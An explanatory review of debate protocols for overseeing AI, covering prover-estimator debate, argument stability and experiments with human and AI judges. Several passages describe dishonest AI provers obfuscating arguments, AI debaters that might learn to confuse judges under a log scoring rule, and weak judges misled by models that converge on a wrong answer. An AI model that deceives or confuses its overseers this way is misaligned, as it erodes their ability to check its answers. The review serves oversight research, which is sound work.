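In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025), one debater, the prover, gives an answer and splits its argument into a few subclaims. The challenger, called the estimator, estimates how likely each subclaim is to be true rather than having to find the error. The prover then chooses one subclaim to examine further and splits it in turn. After a set number of rounds, a human judge checks the last subclaim.

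In each round the prover also has to say whether the estimate $\hat p$ for the current claim was too low ($a=1$), about right ($a=0$) or too high ($a=-1$). Its score for the round is proportional to

$$a\,(z-\hat p),$$

where $z$ is 1 if the claim comes out true and 0 if it comes out false. The estimator's own new estimates determine the chance of each outcome, until the human judge decides in the last round. The estimator loses whatever the prover gains, so it does badly if its estimates are wrong in a direction that the prover can predict, or if they contradict each other from one round to the next.

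Suppose a dishonest prover offers ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. The estimator can give each subclaim a 90% chance of being true while also reporting that they can't all be true, so it still rates the conclusion as false. If the prover picks a subclaim and says 90% is too low, it gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 the tenth time, for an average of zero. Saying "too high" also averages zero. Obfuscation therefore no longer helps the prover, because the estimator wins whenever neither side can locate the error. The estimator can express its doubt as a probability and still win, so nobody has to abstain.

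An honest prover can count on winning only if its argument is stable, meaning that small doubts about the subclaims don't add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. If each subclaim has at most an $\varepsilon$ probability of being wrong, the conclusion must have at most a $\rho\,\varepsilon$ probability of being wrong, where $\rho$ is a fixed number. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two thirds of studies find effective. A quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong before the majority changed, so $\rho$ is 4. In a proof with 1,000 steps that must all be right, $\rho$ is 1,000, and a 0.1% doubt about each step could undermine the whole proof.

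The number of debates needed for a useful training signal also depends on $\rho$, growing roughly as $\rho^d$, where $d$ is the number of rounds. With five rounds, this is about 1,000 debates for $\rho=4$ and 100,000 for $\rho=10$.

The protocol rejects unstable arguments even from honest provers, which in effect puts the burden of proof on the prover. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe this as erring on the side of safety, since the protocol can't distinguish whether an unstable argument is true or false. They suggest that debaters could supply computer-checked proofs for mathematical subclaims and use the protocol for questions that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence. The first version of their main theorem had an error in the definition of stability, which three new co-authors found and corrected in the July 2026 version.

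In *Prover-Estimator Debate*, a shorter account of the original version, Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) say that stable arguments exist whenever there is enough independent evidence, but they leave open how many real questions meet this condition. In a comment on that account, Beth Barnes praised the technical work but said that the protocol doesn't solve the examples from 2020. Barnes had always seen the difficulty as distinguishing long honest arguments from dishonest ones, and a protocol that rejects both leaves that difficulty in place. This seems right, though such a protocol still removes a dishonest debater's reason to obfuscate.

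The theorem also shows only that a good enough estimator exists. The proof's procedure for constructing it needs the right answers, so developers can't run it and would have to hope that ordinary training finds something similar. Guan and Hou (2026) tried this in *When Debate Fails*, using small Llama models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on questions about long texts. The estimator's accuracy stayed at around 60% in the smallest model, its calibration didn't steadily improve in any of them, and the prover barely changed its behaviour. In a transcript from the 3-billion-parameter model, the estimator gave probabilities near 50% at every level.

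Guan and Hou don't consider the result a refutation. They blame a mismatch between the incentives in the theory and the way models learn. Their provers often produced subclaims that had little to do with the original claim, so the experiment is better evidence about small models than about the protocol. In a comparison run without training, the estimator sometimes gave no valid probability, in effect abstaining, and these cases wrongly appeared in the results as perfect scores.

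### What experiments show about judges' doubt

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) let human judges express doubt as a probability. The debaters, mostly students from New York University's debating team, argued over questions about science fiction stories that the judge hadn't read, and could show the judge only short quotations. One debater defended the right answer and the other a wrong one. In a comparison condition called consultancy, the judge talked to a single expert who argued for the wrong answer half the time.

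After each round the judge reported a probability for each answer and chose whether to continue. The judge's score was

$$\log_2 p - 0.05\,t,$$

where $p$ was the final probability given to the right answer and $t$ the number of times the judge had asked for another round. Ignoring the cost of extra rounds, a judge who stayed at 50% scored −1. A judge who was 90% sure scored −0.15 if right and −3.3 if wrong. Admitting complete doubt therefore cost much less than a confident mistake.

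Judges were right in 84% of the 154 debates and 74% of the 96 consultancies. Their stated confidence differed from their accuracy by an average of about 11 percentage points after debates and 17 after consultancies. Michael and colleagues hoped that judges would at least report doubt when an argument became too complex to resolve, and so "fail gracefully". The results support this only partly. When judges were at least 95% sure at the end of a debate, they were right 88% of the time. Accepting only those verdicts would have reduced the error rate from 16% to 12%, a small gain for such a strict threshold. Judges might have done better by waiting, since a quarter of their wrong verdicts in debates came after a single round.

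The scoring rule also gave debaters a reason to confuse the judge. Each debater's score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability the judge gave to its answer, so moving a judge from 20% to 50% raised the score from −2.3 to −1. But the researchers described only 4% of the wrongly judged debates as confusing even for an attentive judge. Human debaters may not have tried very hard to find this strategy, and AI debaters trained with the same scoring rule might find it. The study's GPT-4 debaters did no better in debate than in consultancy, but models of that period argued poorly and repeated their quotations.

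Two studies from 2026 used AI judges that had to give an answer. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested debate as a source of training rewards. A strong model solved a programming or logic problem, a critic agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker judge labelled it correct or incorrect. The critic could take either side, so neither model had to defend a position it believed false. In three of the five pairs of models, the judge's labels were better with the critic than with only the solver's defence, by 7 to 16 points on a measure that gives equal weight to correct and incorrect solutions. Judges in these pairs also accepted wrong solutions less often, by 7 to 10 percentage points. Nearly all of the gain came from the critic's opening statement rather than the later rebuttals.

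In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and debate didn't help. These judges also did less checking once a critic had spoken. The share of correct verdicts in which the judge gpt-oss-20B had verified the solution itself fell from 67–82% without a critic to 16–31% with one. A judge that only summarises what two debaters said would be a good candidate for abstention, but it could only answer "correct" or "incorrect", so it couldn't report that it hadn't checked. Elasky and colleagues recommend testing in advance whether the critic is better than the judge and whether the judge will check the critic's claims, though five pairs of models are too few to establish a general rule.

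*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested cooperation as an alternative to debate on about 620 difficult questions, chosen so that two strong models disagreed and exactly one was right. In debate, both models had to defend their original answers. In cooperation, they looked for the point on which their disagreement depended, and either could adopt the other's answer. Weak AI judges were right 62.1% of the time after cooperation. After debate they were right 49.2% of the time, about as often as if they had tossed a coin. Always trusting the better model of each pair would have given 64.6%, slightly more than cooperation.

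Cooperation also removed the clearest reason to abstain. The two models initially disagreed on every question, which could have given a judge reason to trust neither answer. By the end they still disagreed on only 12, and the judge, GPT-4o-mini, adopted the shared answer in all but two of the other cases. With GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 as the two models, that shared answer was wrong about 40% of the time. Jiang and colleagues call such cases agreement traps. Developers who use this method should record the original disagreement as well as the final answer, because the judge sees little reason for doubt once the models agree.

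None of these experiments compared debate judges who could abstain with judges who couldn't, and no published study appears to have done so. Michael and colleagues came closest by asking judges for probabilities, but all their judges worked under the same rule. Showing judges existing debates and giving some of them an "undecided" button would reveal how often they used it and whether their remaining verdicts improved, but not how the button changes the debaters. To learn that, a developer would have to train separate pairs of debaters under each of the four rules, on questions with known answers, and test them all with the same judges.
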